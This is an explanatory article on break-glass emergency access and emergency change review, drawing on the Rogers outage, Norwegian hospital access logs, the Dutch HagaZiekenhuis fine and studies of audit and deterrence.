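# Break-glass emergency access and review of urgent changes after the fact

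## Emergency changes, emergency access and review afterwards

Break-glass access is a deliberate, recorded way to bypass a computer system's normal access controls in an emergency. Hospitals, banks and companies that run large online services usually restrict who can enter the live systems that patients and customers depend on, and require approval before an engineer changes them. These controls prevent mistakes and abuse, but in an outage or a medical emergency the delay they cause can do more damage than the mistakes they prevent. Many organisations therefore let staff bypass these controls in an emergency and rely on retroactive review, which checks afterwards whether the action was justified and done correctly.

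Staff may need emergency access when their company's own phones and internet are down, as happened at Rogers Communications, a national telephone and internet company in Canada, on 8 July 2022. At 4:43 that morning, Rogers staff deleted a filter from some of its routers during a planned upgrade. Without the filter, those routers flooded the core of the network with routing data, and by 4:58 the core routers had run out of memory and stopped carrying traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers's plan for critical incidents called for a director to open a "war room" and call in a team, but most of its staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections. Staff took just over two hours to reach the network operations centre, and close to five hours passed before Rogers sent out SIM cards from other carriers so that they could talk to one another. This account comes from *Assessment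 of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners prepared for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator.

In the Rogers outage that Xona Partners describe, the people directing the response could not easily reach each other, and the engineers could not reach the routers, because the network that Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the same core that had failed. Technicians had to travel to the sites, and Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Xona Partners do not describe a particular manager whose approval was missing.

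### Normal, standard and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, usually distinguishes three types of change, as the software vendor BMC explains. With a normal change, the organisation assesses and approves the change before making it. A standard change is low-risk and repeatable, and the organisation approves it once, in advance, rather than before each use. An emergency change goes through a shortened procedure because delay would cause or prolong serious harm. The University of Edinburgh gives the example of patching software in response to a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that had no fix when the attackers found it.

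The procedure for an emergency change begins with a declaration that the situation qualifies. Organisations check this declaration because staff may be tempted to misuse the category. The University of Ottawa's *Information Technology (IT) Change Management* (2022) prohibits staff from approving or carrying out an emergency change unless it relates to a high-severity incident. The university explains that people otherwise tend to label a change an emergency simply because they forgot to record it beforehand. Similarly, under UCF IT's *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017) at the University of Central Florida, a normal change does not become an emergency because it missed the approving board's deadline. Ottawa also has an "urgent" category, which can be used for late changes that are not emergencies but cannot wait for the normal cycle.

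A small group can approve an emergency change. For a normal change at Central Florida, at least half the voting members of a board of senior leaders must take part, and the vote must be unanimous. For an emergency, two board members and the owner of the change are enough. Ottawa lets the on-call IT manager approve an emergency change alone. That manager is also responsible for ending the incident, and so has a reason to approve the change. For complex cases with a large impact, Ottawa can quickly convene an emergency board to impartially assess whether the change is necessary and how risky it is.

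The engineer then makes the change as soon as practical. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* allows staff to document an emergency change afterwards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which sets technology-risk rules for the European financial sector, requires firms to document and reassess every emergency change, including patches and workarounds, after it is in place, and to decide whether to approve it. Approval at that stage is too late to prevent the change, but it can determine whether the change stays and whether a workaround entered at night becomes a permanent part of the system.

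The value of the quick approval in the middle is open to doubt. *Emergency Changes*, an article on the trade website ITSM.tools, says the old emergency board was often a "rubber stamp" that let the change manager share the blame. ITIL 4, the framework's fourth version, does not mention an emergency board in its guidance on changes and leaves the decision to a "change authority", which need not be a committee. The article gives no figures, so the "rubber stamp" claim is one practitioner's impression. If it is even partly right, the later review is the only real check on many emergency changes.

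### Permission to make a change, and access to the system

An emergency change procedure sets out who can approve an urgent change, but an engineer with approval may still be unable to log in. Once Rogers' management network went down, no quick approval would have let its remote staff into the routers. Conversely, an engineer with a permanent login can change a system at once, with or without approval. People often use "emergency" to cover both approval and access, but the Commission's regulation deals with changes and access in separate articles. Under the access article, firms must assign emergency access on a need-to-use or ad hoc basis and make sure that they can identify who did what in their systems at all times.

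Standing access means permissions that an account holds all the time, whether or not anyone needs them. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a company that proposes an alternative, describes a breach at Microsoft in which attackers got into an old test account. The account still had access to an application with elevated permissions, which the attackers used to reach corporate mailboxes.

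Just-in-time access replaces permanent permissions with temporary ones. A person requests a permission for a stated reason and a limited time, and the system withdraws it automatically when the time runs out. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on access control at Google, mentions one form in which a person who has been denied access can obtain it temporarily if a second person approves.

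That arrangement needs a working system to grant the request. Break-glass access is for when that system isn't working or is too slow. Barrett and colleagues trace the name to fire alarms with the instruction to break the glass in an emergency. They describe a faulty update that makes the authorisation system refuse large numbers of people, so that the engineers who could repair it need a way around it.

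A hidden back door also bypasses normal access controls. A programmer might leave a secret password in a hospital's software to save time on future repairs. The programmer may mean well, and the password may even help the hospital in an emergency. But the hospital does not know that the password exists, so it cannot decide who may use it, monitor its use or review what happened. Barrett and colleagues instead want a break-glass mechanism that is restricted to a small group, closely monitored, and regularly tested by the responsible teams so that it works when needed.

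Bistolfi and colleagues object that companies use emergencies as an excuse to leave powerful accounts permanently open. They cite the Microsoft breach as proof, but it is weak evidence because the account involved was for testing, not emergencies. Their remedy is more persuasive. They propose an emergency account that has no permissions of its own and can only request them. Several people approve the request, the system opens access for a very short period, and the security team gets an immediate alert. This is probably the better design most of the time, because a thief who steals the account gets nothing without the approvals. It would have helped little in the first hours at Rogers, when people could not call one another, or in the Google example, where the system that would grant the request is itself broken.

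### A check afterwards in place of a check beforehand

Emergency changes and break-glass access involve the same trade. The organisation gives up some or all of its check beforehand, and in return the person who acts must record what happened, justify it and cooperate with a check afterwards. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) argue for this trade in terms security staff would recognise. They say that too little access is in effect a denial of service, because it stops employees from doing their jobs much as a denial-of-service attack stops people from using a system.

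The computer scientist Dean Povey gave an early formal statement of the idea in a 1999 paper that called it "optimistic security". A companion paper, *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999), applied it to the Unix operating system. Povey divided the actions a user might attempt into legitimate, dangerous and questionable ones. Questionable actions may be proper but need privileges that the user does not normally have. In Povey's example, a user with a critical deadline comes in early, finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration, and cannot find the administrator. An ordinary access system would block the user from fixing it, but an optimistic one allows the repair and logs it, and the administrator decides later whether it was reasonable.

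Under Povey's rules, the system may run a questionable action only if somebody has certified a compensating action, a step that returns the data to a valid state. The system must establish who the user is, and an administrator must have authorised that user for that kind of action. The system must also record everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action in a log that accepts additions but no alterations. Povey called such an action a "partially-formed transaction". The only guarantee that the data stay sound is that the action can be undone. A prototype named tudo did this for files on the Solaris version of Unix by saving a copy of a file before a user changed it.

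All this assumes that users mostly behave, that they rarely need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair what goes wrong. Povey acknowledged that the last assumption is weak. If a user loosens the permissions on the file that lists a system's accounts, someone else can take advantage before the administrator reads the log, and restoring the permissions will not undo what that person did.

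Povey thought accounting systems a poor fit, because the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, and named health care as a field where the trade-off may be worthwhile. US health privacy rules contain a version of it. The eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires hospitals and others who hold electronic patient records to have procedures for obtaining necessary patient information during an emergency, and mechanisms that record and examine activity in the systems holding those records. It leaves the design open, so a hospital can comply with an on-screen override button or by other means. The government had planned to finish an overhaul of these security rules in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), so the present wording stands for now.

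Povey's scheme also has a gap when applied to patient records. A hospital can restore an entry that a nurse changed wrongly, but no compensating action can make the nurse forget a diagnosis. When someone uses emergency access only to read a record, the later check can only deter or punish misuse, or lead the hospital to change who has access.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

Whether to skip prior approval in a given case is partly a matter of arithmetic. Waiting has a cost, which grows by the minute. It also has a benefit, which is the harm that the reviewer would have prevented. Skip the approval when

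cost per minute of delay × minutes of waiting > chance that the change does harm × share of such errors that review would catch × cost of that harm

In a hypothetical outage that costs a company $10,000 a minute, an engineer has a fix ready, but the approver will need 20 minutes to respond. The fix has a 5% chance of making things worse, a reviewer would catch half of such errors, and an error that got through would cost $2 million. Waiting would cost 10,000 × 20 = $200,000, while review would save an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 2,000,000 = $50,000, so the engineer should apply the fix without waiting. If the outage cost only $500 a minute, the same wait would cost $10,000, and the engineer should wait for the approver.

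With these numbers, skipping approval is worthwhile once the outage costs more than $2,500 a minute. If the outage costs $10,000 a minute, the break-even wait is five minutes, so a company that can reliably get an answer faster than that has little need to skip approval even in an expensive outage. With the original wait, the chance of harm would have to reach 20% before waiting made sense at $10,000 a minute, so the risk estimate can be well off without changing the decision. A rubber stamp catches almost nothing, which makes the right-hand side almost zero, so waiting for one is a waste whatever the outage costs.

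Reversibility, which Povey insists on, also lowers the value of reviewing a fix first. If a quick way to undo the fix cuts the cost of an error from $2 million to $200,000, review is worth only $5,000, and acting at once becomes the better choice even when delay costs only $500 a minute.

Real organisations seldom know these quantities well. Xona Partners advise telecommunications companies to calculate what an outage costs them, which would at least supply the left-hand side before it is needed. The chance of harm is harder to estimate. Rogers initially rated its seven-phase upgrade "High" risk, but its risk algorithm lowered the rating because of earlier successes, and by the sixth phase, which deleted the filter, it was "Low". The change therefore went ahead without extra scrutiny, higher approval or a laboratory test. Nobody can know whether a more senior approver would have noticed the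 error. But this was planned work with no outage to end, so waiting would have done very little harm, and by the rule even a modest chance of catching the error justified the delay.

The rule doesn't account for misuse. Its chance of harm covers only honest mistakes, not cases such as an employee declaring an emergency to read a former partner's medical file. The person who wants to skip approval is also usually the one who estimates the harm from waiting. They can deliberately exaggerate that estimate to justify skipping approval, or may do so unintentionally when deciding at four in the morning.

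The test also doesn't account for habit, because it is applied to each decision separately. A hundred bypasses can each pass it and together overwhelm the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, the audits can turn into rubber stamps and break-glass use "can become an everyday occurrence". The organisation then has no effective check on a bypass, either before or after it happens.

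## How often exceptional access is used: a Norwegian hospital and other measured rates

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of electronic patient records at one Norwegian hospital. They concluded that staff used exceptions to the normal access rules so often and so widely that the exceptions had become routine.

The hospital used role-based access, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as nurse on a surgical ward, and everyone who holds the role gets them. A nurse can open the records of patients on that ward without an extra step. For records that the role does not cover, Norwegian systems generally offer two exceptions, and neither needs another person's approval. One is for ordinary work that the rules have missed. The user gives a reason, often from a preset list, and the record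 opens. The other is emergency access, the equivalent of break-glass access. The user typically has to state a reason, retype a password, repeat the procedure for different parts of the record and finish within a time limit.

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), reports counts from eight hospitals in central Norway that used the same Siemens record system. Hystad's master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), summarises them. In one month, staff used the ordinary exception 54,096 times, which Hystad gives as 17% of all record openings. They used emergency access 67 times.

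These figures don't quite match. If 54,096 is 17% of all openings, there were about 318,000 openings, and 67 is 0.02% of that, not the 0.07% Hystad gives. If 0.07% is right, there were about 96,000 openings, and the 54,096 uses made up more than half of them. At least one of the two percentages is therefore wrong or refers to a different total.

With either total, the ordinary exception was part of normal work, and staff used it roughly 800 times as often as emergency access. A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, produced a similar figure. Hystad reports that staff there used the exception for about 15% of all the documents they opened.

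### Why the exception became routine

Roles are based on the hospital's departments, but patients often move between them. Hystad describes how a patient's diagnosis can change several times and how the patient can go back and forth for tests and treatment. Each move can involve staff whose roles don't cover the patient's record. Rostad found that staff were even locked out of the records of patients on their own ward, because someone had registered those patients incorrectly in the administrative system. In a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that lack of access had prevented them from doing some of their work.

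The exception was also easy to use, requiring a few clicks and a reason. In the spring of 2014, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, tested the record systems at four hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the country's hospitals. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that all four systems accepted any word or character as a reason. Staff complained that the preset reasons did not match their work. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason. When the project interviewed 17 heavy users, about half called the exception irritating and the other half said that you get used to it.

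For someone with a patient waiting, using exceptional access with a few clicks is much easier than asking an administrator to change a role. The person who asks for the change does all the work, while most of the benefit goes to colleagues who will need the same record later. Staff therefore keep using exceptional access, and the gap in the rules remains.

Review afterwards was supposed to keep this in check, but Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and so many of the reasons were preset or uninformative. If a reviewer needed five minutes to check each use of the exception, the 54,096 uses in Rostad's month would take about 4,500 hours, or a month's work for some 30 people. The 67 emergency uses would take less than six hours. A Norwegian simulation study, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, also found that a complete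 audit was unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

The hospitals checked very little. Riksrevisjonen found that St. Olavs Hospital, the largest trust in central Norway, made about ten log checks a year. The University Hospital of North Norway made 45 in three years. Oslo University Hospital had more than 100 million record openings a year and mainly checked openings of records belonging to well-known people and to patients who had raised a suspicion. Only one of the 16 departments the auditors tested checked on its own initiative whether staff were following the rules.

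These causes reinforce one another. Missing rules produce exceptions, and the exceptions fill the log until nobody reads it. Nobody asks staff why they used the exception, whether they used it properly or to snoop, so the people who write the rules don't learn what is missing.

Emergency access avoided this, probably because staff had an easier way to do ordinary work. Norway's code of conduct for health information also requires hospitals to follow up every emergency use as a deviation from the rules. That is manageable with a few dozen cases a month, and the Bergen trust reviewed its emergency log monthly but made other checks only occasionally. If the hospital had used a single override for everything, those 67 cases would have been hard to find among tens of thousands of others.

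An override can also stay exceptional if few people need the information behind it. In *From Legislation to Practice*, a case study of break-glass access in health care, user logs showed that the extra step kept more unauthorised people out of genetic reports. Most hospital staff need patient records from other departments to do a day's work, but they can probably do it without genetic reports.

### Turning exceptions into rules

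Rostad and Edsberg thought the log could be more useful for repairing the rules than for catching people. When staff gave an informative reason, they described a need that the normal rules had failed to meet, and the hospital could look for a way to meet it without an exception. Rostad and Edsberg wanted more structured and detailed logging to make this easier.

A hospital could do this by grouping the exceptions by role, department and reason, and looking for recurring combinations. It would then check whether its systems already held information that could have shown that the staff member needed the record. For example, if outpatient staff keep using the exception for patients who have appointments, the booking itself could give them access to the record.

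Based on the logs, Rostad recommended six new preset reasons, including referrals from doctors, requests from patients or relatives, and the release of information to insurers and lawyers. A better list of reasons makes the log easier to read and audit, but users still have to override the rules each time. To reduce the number of exceptions, the hospital has to change who normally gets access.

Norway handles this with decision-based access, which has been part of the national standard for patient records since 2001. Access depends on a decision about the patient's care as well as on the user's role. Hystad repeats an example from the standard, in which a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year and registers that decision. A year later, a different doctor opens the record to carry out the check-up. The system allows this because the doctor's role covers such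 check-ups and the surgeon's decision shows that this patient needs one, and it logs the reason.

DIPS, the largest supplier of Norwegian hospital record systems, built a system that opens a record automatically in 16 situations, such as when the patient is on the ward, has an appointment or is on the operating list. Outside those situations, staff use a "green light" exception and pick from up to 15 standard reasons. In emergencies, they can use a "blue light", which requires a written explanation and opens nearly all of the patient's medical data.

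The simulation study predicted that moving to decision-based access would ease the auditing problem and save staff considerable time. Sørlandet Hospital, a trust in southern Norway with about 6,600 users of its record system, made the move in October 2012. In August and September 2013, its staff still opened records by exception 33,577 times, about 550 times a day, and Hystad obtained the reasons they gave.

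| Reason given at Sørlandet, August–September 2013 | Openings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Request from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Request from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

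About three exceptions a day were for emergencies. Much of the rest looks like office work. The trust's 588 secretaries used exceptions about 20 times each over the two months, compared with fewer than eight times per senior doctor, and accounted for about a third of the total.

A hospital can foresee that patients, clinicians and insurers will ask for information, but it is harder to write a rule that grants access automatically when they do. When a patient phones with a question, nothing in the booking system shows that the secretary who answers needs the record. Someone would have to register the call first, which may take as long as choosing a reason from a list. Some of these exceptions will probably remain however good the rules are.

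The largest category is hard to interpret from the log alone. Staff may really have opened 10,000 records for quality assurance in two months, but Hystad also raises the possibility that users pick the most convenient reason, even when they know it is wrong.

These figures also cannot show whether decision-based access worked. Judging that would require the total number of openings at Sørlandet and a count from before the change. The comparison would still be difficult, because the trust gave staff wider normal access than it had originally wanted. It did so partly because DIPS could not follow the course of treatment for every group of users, and partly because staff found the frequent exceptions cumbersome. A fall in exceptions can therefore come from better rules or from letting more people into more records.

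Hystad also surveyed a panel of Sørlandet staff. They ranked as the biggest problem that too few situations open a record automatically, closely followed by having too few suitable reasons to choose from. The panel members agreed only weakly on the order, so the ranking is weak evidence. But Rostad had found the same problem in the logs of a different system some years earlier.

### What a rate depends on

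Exception rates also depend on settings largely unrelated to staff behaviour. Riksrevisjonen found that a record generally stayed open to staff for 14 days after the patient left at Oslo, compared with 60 days at Bergen. A secretary finishing the paperwork after three weeks would therefore need an exception only in Oslo. An exception lasted an hour in Oslo and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway, so a day's work on one record could count several times in Oslo but only once in the north. At the northern hospital, one person's exception also opened the record to other staff for those 24 hours, and a count of exceptions would leave out their access.

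Oslo and St. Olavs did not use emergency access at all, so their rate of zero is not a measure of how many emergencies they had. St. Olavs gave a large number of staff the right to use the ordinary exception, and in Oslo's version of DIPS that exception opened almost as much as emergency access would have.

The hospital rates are a poor guide to how often engineers at a bank or an online service bypass their controls. Clinicians see new patients every day, while engineers tend to work on the same systems for months, so fixed permissions should cover more of the engineers' work. For engineers, emergency changes and uses of break-glass access are also separate counts, since an outage may involve one or both.

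The choice of total matters as much for emergency changes as for patient records. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month, of which 9,000 are standard, 900 are normal and 100 are emergency changes. Emergencies make up 1% of all changes, but 10% of those that needed an individual decision. If the company then automates its releases and adds 10,000 standard changes a month, emergencies drop to 0.5% of all changes, even though there are as many as before.

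Useful figures on emergency changes would therefore include the number of changes of each type over a stated period. They would also include how many of the emergency changes belonged to an actual incident, how many were late paperwork (a misuse that Ottawa and Central Florida prohibit in their procedures), how many reviewers later rejected, and how many caused further trouble. If a company's reviewers never reject a change, its engineers may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading what they approve.

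For break-glass access, the company should record how many times it was used, how many people and systems were involved, and how long each session lasted. It should report drills separately, since regular testing produces some uses even in a quiet month. Twenty uses by one team on one system probably mean the team lacks a permission it needs, while 20 uses spread across 20 outages look much more like emergencies.

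The company should also report how many engineers have standing access to the same systems. If most of them can log in at any time, they don't need to break the glass, and a near-zero rate of emergency access only means that the ordinary controls are loose. The emergency figures from Oslo and St. Olavs had the same problem.

### Would an approver have said yes?

Even a well-made count of exceptional access can't show whether people use it because a rule is badly drawn or because they are undisciplined. To find out, someone has to look at individual cases and ask whether the person would have got approval if they had asked at the time.

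A specialist might open the record of a patient on another ward because a colleague there wants an opinion. Any manager would have approved this and would do so again, so the access rule is wrong and the hospital should change it. A manager would have refused an employee who wanted to open a former partner's record, so that case requires no new rule.

The same question applies to engineers. If someone uses emergency access every Friday to restart a stuck program, an approver would agree each time, and the company could make the restart a standard change. If an engineer calls a change an emergency because the board's deadline has passed, the approver might like the change itself and still tell the engineer to wait a week. So the question has to be whether the approver would have allowed this action at that time and by that route. If reviewers asked only whether the change was sensible, they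 would also pass changes that should have waited.

An organisation can ask this about a random sample of exceptions instead of every case. The managers who would have decided those cases review them, seeing only what the person knew at the time. If managers approve nearly all the cases with a particular reason, that reason should probably become a rule.

A sample is much weaker evidence about misuse. Even if managers would have approved all of 200 randomly chosen cases, up to 1.5% of all the exceptions could still be improper, at 95% confidence. With 54,096 exceptions in a month, that would be about 800. Some misuse is to be expected, since 17.6% of the 395 health workers in the survey admitted reading a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. Finding those cases requires other methods, which search the log for unusual patterns.

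The test also needs honest reasons and managers who are willing to refuse. Nobody can judge a request when the stated reason is just a full stop. A manager who approves everything will make every rule look badly drawn, so it would be worth slipping into the sample a few invented requests that should clearly be refused.

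## How misuse is found: a Dutch hospital, a warning trial and methods of log review

In early 2018, 197 staff at HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, opened the medical record of a television celebrity who was a patient there. The hospital investigated and concluded that 100 of them had no right to do so, a number it later corrected to 85. These figures come from *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the hospital. The hospital gave 85 employees an official warning, according to DutchNews.nl's *Hospital reprimands 85 staff for peeking at celebrity's medical files* (2018).

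By the hospital's final count, the other 112 people had a legitimate reason for opening the record. The Dutch government told parliament, in an answer published by the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, that dozens of professionals take part in treating a patient who is admitted to hospital, which helps explain the number. A large number of openings can therefore draw a reviewer's attention to a record, but it cannot show which of the people who opened it were snooping.

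HagaZiekenhuis based each employee's permissions on a role and a department or medical specialism. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' investigation report, *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), staff needed break-glass access to look up a patient who was not on their department's appointment schedule, work list or list of occupied beds, or to open a record belonging to a specialism that their permissions did not cover. In either case, a warning screen appeared and staff had to enter a reason before they could go ahead. The system logged every opening of a record, whether or not the screen had appeared.

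In April 2018 the hospital found that it had set many permissions too broadly. Some of the 85 may therefore have opened the celebrity's record in the ordinary way, without seeing the warning. A review limited to break-glass access would have missed anyone who did.

### A complete log and seven checks

The authority's investigators examined the hospital's practices in October 2018, about nine months after the snooping. They found its access policy, logging and staff training adequate, but it failed on checking the logs and verifying the identity of people who logged in.

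Between January and October 2018, HagaZiekenhuis checked the log of one record on its own initiative, the celebrity's, which stood out because so many people had opened it. The hospital checked six other records at the request of patients or employees and found nothing wrong. It had no software to detect unusual patterns or to raise an alert when the number of openings passed a set limit. Even the check of the celebrity's record may have been prompted from outside, since a member of parliament alleged that the hospital reported the breach only after a television programme had asked about it.

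The hospital's own policy required staff to check one randomly chosen record every two months and to check break-glass access regularly. The hospital told investigators that it had not done the random checks because the breach had kept everyone busy.

Each check was slow because an employee had to go through the log line by line and work out whether each person belonged to the team treating the patient. The hospital estimated that one employee needed about eight hours to produce the log, fill in missing details and establish who was on the team. It estimated that this was a third to a half of the work in a full investigation, which would therefore take 16 to 24 hours. HagaZiekenhuis had about 28,500 admissions in 2017. Checking the records for 1% of them, at eight hours each, would take 2,280 hours a year, more than a full-time job.

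Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not accept this as an excuse. It requires hospitals to check logs systematically and to focus on places where misuse is likely, and considers random samples and complaints insufficient. During the proceedings, HagaZiekenhuis proposed to review all break-glass access weekly. The authority agreed that this would be enough for those cases, but rejected the plan to check only six other records a year, because staff can also misuse their normal permissions. It reasoned that if the hospital could review all break-glass access by hand, it could also check more than six other records.

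The weak login made the log less reliable. Staff could log in with only a username and password. Those who used their staff card could then log in at any workstation for four hours by presenting the card, without entering a password or PIN again. Anyone who logged in with a colleague's password, or with a colleague's card during those four hours, would appear in the log as that colleague.

In June 2019 the authority fined the hospital €460,000. The fine consisted of a standard €310,000, plus €75,000 because the violation was serious and had lasted a long time, and €75,000 because the hospital had been negligent. According to Enforcement Tracker, an online database of fines under European privacy law, the authority also threatened a separate penalty of €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000, if the hospital did not improve its security by early October.

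The District Court of The Hague reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021. According to *GDPR decisions* (2021), by the law firm Holst, Advokater, the court considered the standard amount reasonable but the additions too high, and cut them from €150,000 to €40,000. The hospital had taken steps against unauthorised access, and while contesting the fine it had introduced a second login factor and tightened its checks. The court took this as a sign that the hospital was willing to cooperate.

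The Dutch data protection authority also fined OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, €440,000 for shortcomings between 2018 and 2020, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* (2021). These included a failure to check properly who had opened which records, as at HagaZiekenhuis.

### How much review is enough to deter

HagaZiekenhuis argued that missing log checks had not caused the breach. A check does come too late to stop the reading itself, but staff who expect one may decide not to look. Someone who weighs the risks will refrain from misuse if

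share of accesses reviewed × chance that a review recognises misuse × penalty > gain from misuse

Suppose an employee at HagaZiekenhuis would regard dismissal as a loss of €50,000, and a reviewer recognises misuse half the time. If the hospital has 28,500 admissions a year and checks six records at random, the chance of it checking a particular patient's record is about 1 in 4,750. The expected penalty for snooping is then 50,000 × 0.5 ÷ 4,750, or about €5. That would not deter an employee who values seeing a neighbour's record at more than €5. If the hospital reviews every use of break-glass access, the expected penalty for misusing it rises to €25,000.

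A harsher penalty does little to deter misuse when such a small share of records is reviewed. After the breach, the hospital announced that it would immediately dismiss anyone who read the record of a patient they were not treating, the Dutch technology news site Computable reported. If employees regard an official warning as a loss of €1,000, replacing warnings with dismissal raises the expected penalty from about ten cents to about €5. The hospital also announced more spot checks. Checking 600 records a year instead of six would raise the expected penalty to more than €500.

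Hospitals need to review more accesses to deter staff who want money than staff who are curious. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) repeats an estimate that a medical record sells for about $1,000 on the dark web. That price seems high for an ordinary record. But if an employee could make €1,000 from one, the hospital would have to review more than 4% of accesses to deter the sale, assuming the same penalty and the same chance of recognising misuse.

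The condition does not apply to a thief who uses a stolen password. The log identifies the account's owner as the user, so the thief escapes the penalty. Raising the penalty therefore does not deter the thief, and the hospital has to detect this kind of misuse while it can still block the account.

The condition also assumes that employees know how likely a review is, but they act on how likely they believe it is. The staff at HagaZiekenhuis probably did not know how few records the hospital checked, and people who open a celebrity's record on impulse may not think about review at all. A hospital can therefore deter more misuse either by reviewing more or by convincing staff that it does review.

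### A warning by email

John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai published a trial of email warnings, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information*, in the medical journal JAMA Network Open in 2022. Monitoring software at a large academic medical centre in the United States had flagged 444 employees for opening patients' records without authorisation. Of these, 219 received a warning by email and 225 did not.

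Only 4 of the 219 employees who received the email (2%) opened a record without authorisation again, compared with 90 of 225 (40%) in the other group. The email was therefore associated with a reduction of about 95% in the rate of repeat offences.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The journal labels the study a nonrandomised trial, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. But the email almost certainly worked at this hospital, because if it had no effect, the unwarned group would need to have had about 20 times as many people inclined to repeat the offence to explain the result.

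The amount of misuse the warnings prevented is less certain, because the researchers relied on monitoring to identify repeat offenders. An employee who started using a colleague's login, or who worked out what kind of access the software flags, would have counted as reformed. The trial was also limited to one hospital and to people the software had already caught, so it provides little evidence on whether warnings stop a first offence. Culbertson headed Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and so had a commercial interest in a good result.

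The email probably worked because it mentioned a recent access, which showed employees that someone had noticed. A general warning can't do that. HagaZiekenhuis showed its break-glass warning to everyone who went outside their permissions, and a nurse who sees the same screen every day and hears nothing more will reasonably conclude that nobody is checking.

Forty per cent of the people who received no warning misused their access again, although the software had recorded what they did. Logging therefore seems to deter very little misuse when nobody acts on the log.

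A hospital could send these emails without first doing a full investigation, which would have taken two or three working days per record at HagaZiekenhuis. Some recipients will have done nothing wrong, so it would be fairer to ask them why they accessed the record than to accuse them.

### Setting aside accesses that have an explanation

Checking a record at HagaZiekenhuis mostly meant establishing that the people who had opened it were allowed to do so. Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, proposed a way to automate this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). They assumed that clinicians usually open a record for a reason, and that there is a trace of that reason elsewhere in the hospital's database.

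Their software starts with a log entry, such as a doctor opening a patient's record, and looks for a chain of database entries that connects the patient to the doctor. The simplest chain is an appointment between the two. A longer one might link the patient to a surgeon through an appointment, and the surgeon to the user through the department where both work. Each type of chain is a template that the software can apply to the whole log. Fabbri and LeFevre also had the software search for templates itself, looking for chains that explain many log entries. An administrator can then decide which templates are good enough reasons to open a record.

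Hospital databases often omit some of the links between patients and the staff who treat them. An appointment typically lists the doctor but not the nurse who assists, so the nurse's access would look unexplained. To address this, Fabbri and LeFevre identified groups of staff who regularly open the same patients' records. If a nurse belongs to the same group as the doctor, the doctor's appointment can explain the nurse's access too. In a test on logs from the University of Michigan's hospitals, the method explained more than 90% of accesses.

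Such software reduces the number of people a reviewer has to check. If it had accounted for 100 of the 112 legitimate users in the HagaZiekenhuis case, the reviewer would have had 97 people left to check instead of all 197, and 85 of those 97 would have been snooping.

However, an explanation shows only that a good reason existed, and the person may have opened the record for a different one. A nurse whose former husband is a patient on her ward has a valid explanation for opening his record, even if she reads it to prepare for a custody dispute. Broad templates make this worse. If a template accepts anyone who works in the same department as someone who treated the patient, the software will clear every curious colleague in that department. Narrow templates clear fewer snoopers but leave more innocent accesses for the reviewer to read. Someone who can book appointments could also create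 an explanation by booking one before opening the record.

The method is probably most useful at hospitals with broad permissions. It would add less to Norway's decision-based access, which checks much the same information before a record opens. Searching the same database afterwards will rarely explain the remaining exceptions, unless the search includes data the access rules don't use or someone has since registered the appointment.

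### Allocating reviews when people adapt

Even after such filtering, a hospital may have more unexplained accesses than it can review. If it reviews only the most sensitive ones, such as those to celebrities' records, staff may notice, and those who want to snoop can turn to records that nobody reviews.

Suppose a hospital has 200 openings of celebrities' records each month and 20,000 openings of other records. A reviewer recognises misuse half the time, and the penalty is equivalent to a €10,000 loss for the employee. Looking at a celebrity's record is worth €500 to a potential snooper, and looking at an ordinary record is worth €50. The deterrence condition then requires the hospital to review slightly more than 10% of the celebrity openings and 1% of the others, or just over 220 openings a month.

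If the hospital instead reviewed the same share of celebrity and ordinary openings, it would need just over 2,020 reviews to achieve the same result. If it reviewed all 200 celebrity openings, it would have only 20 of its 220 reviews left for ordinary ones. The expected penalty for opening an ordinary record would then drop to €5, which is less than a snooper would gain from looking at a neighbour's record.

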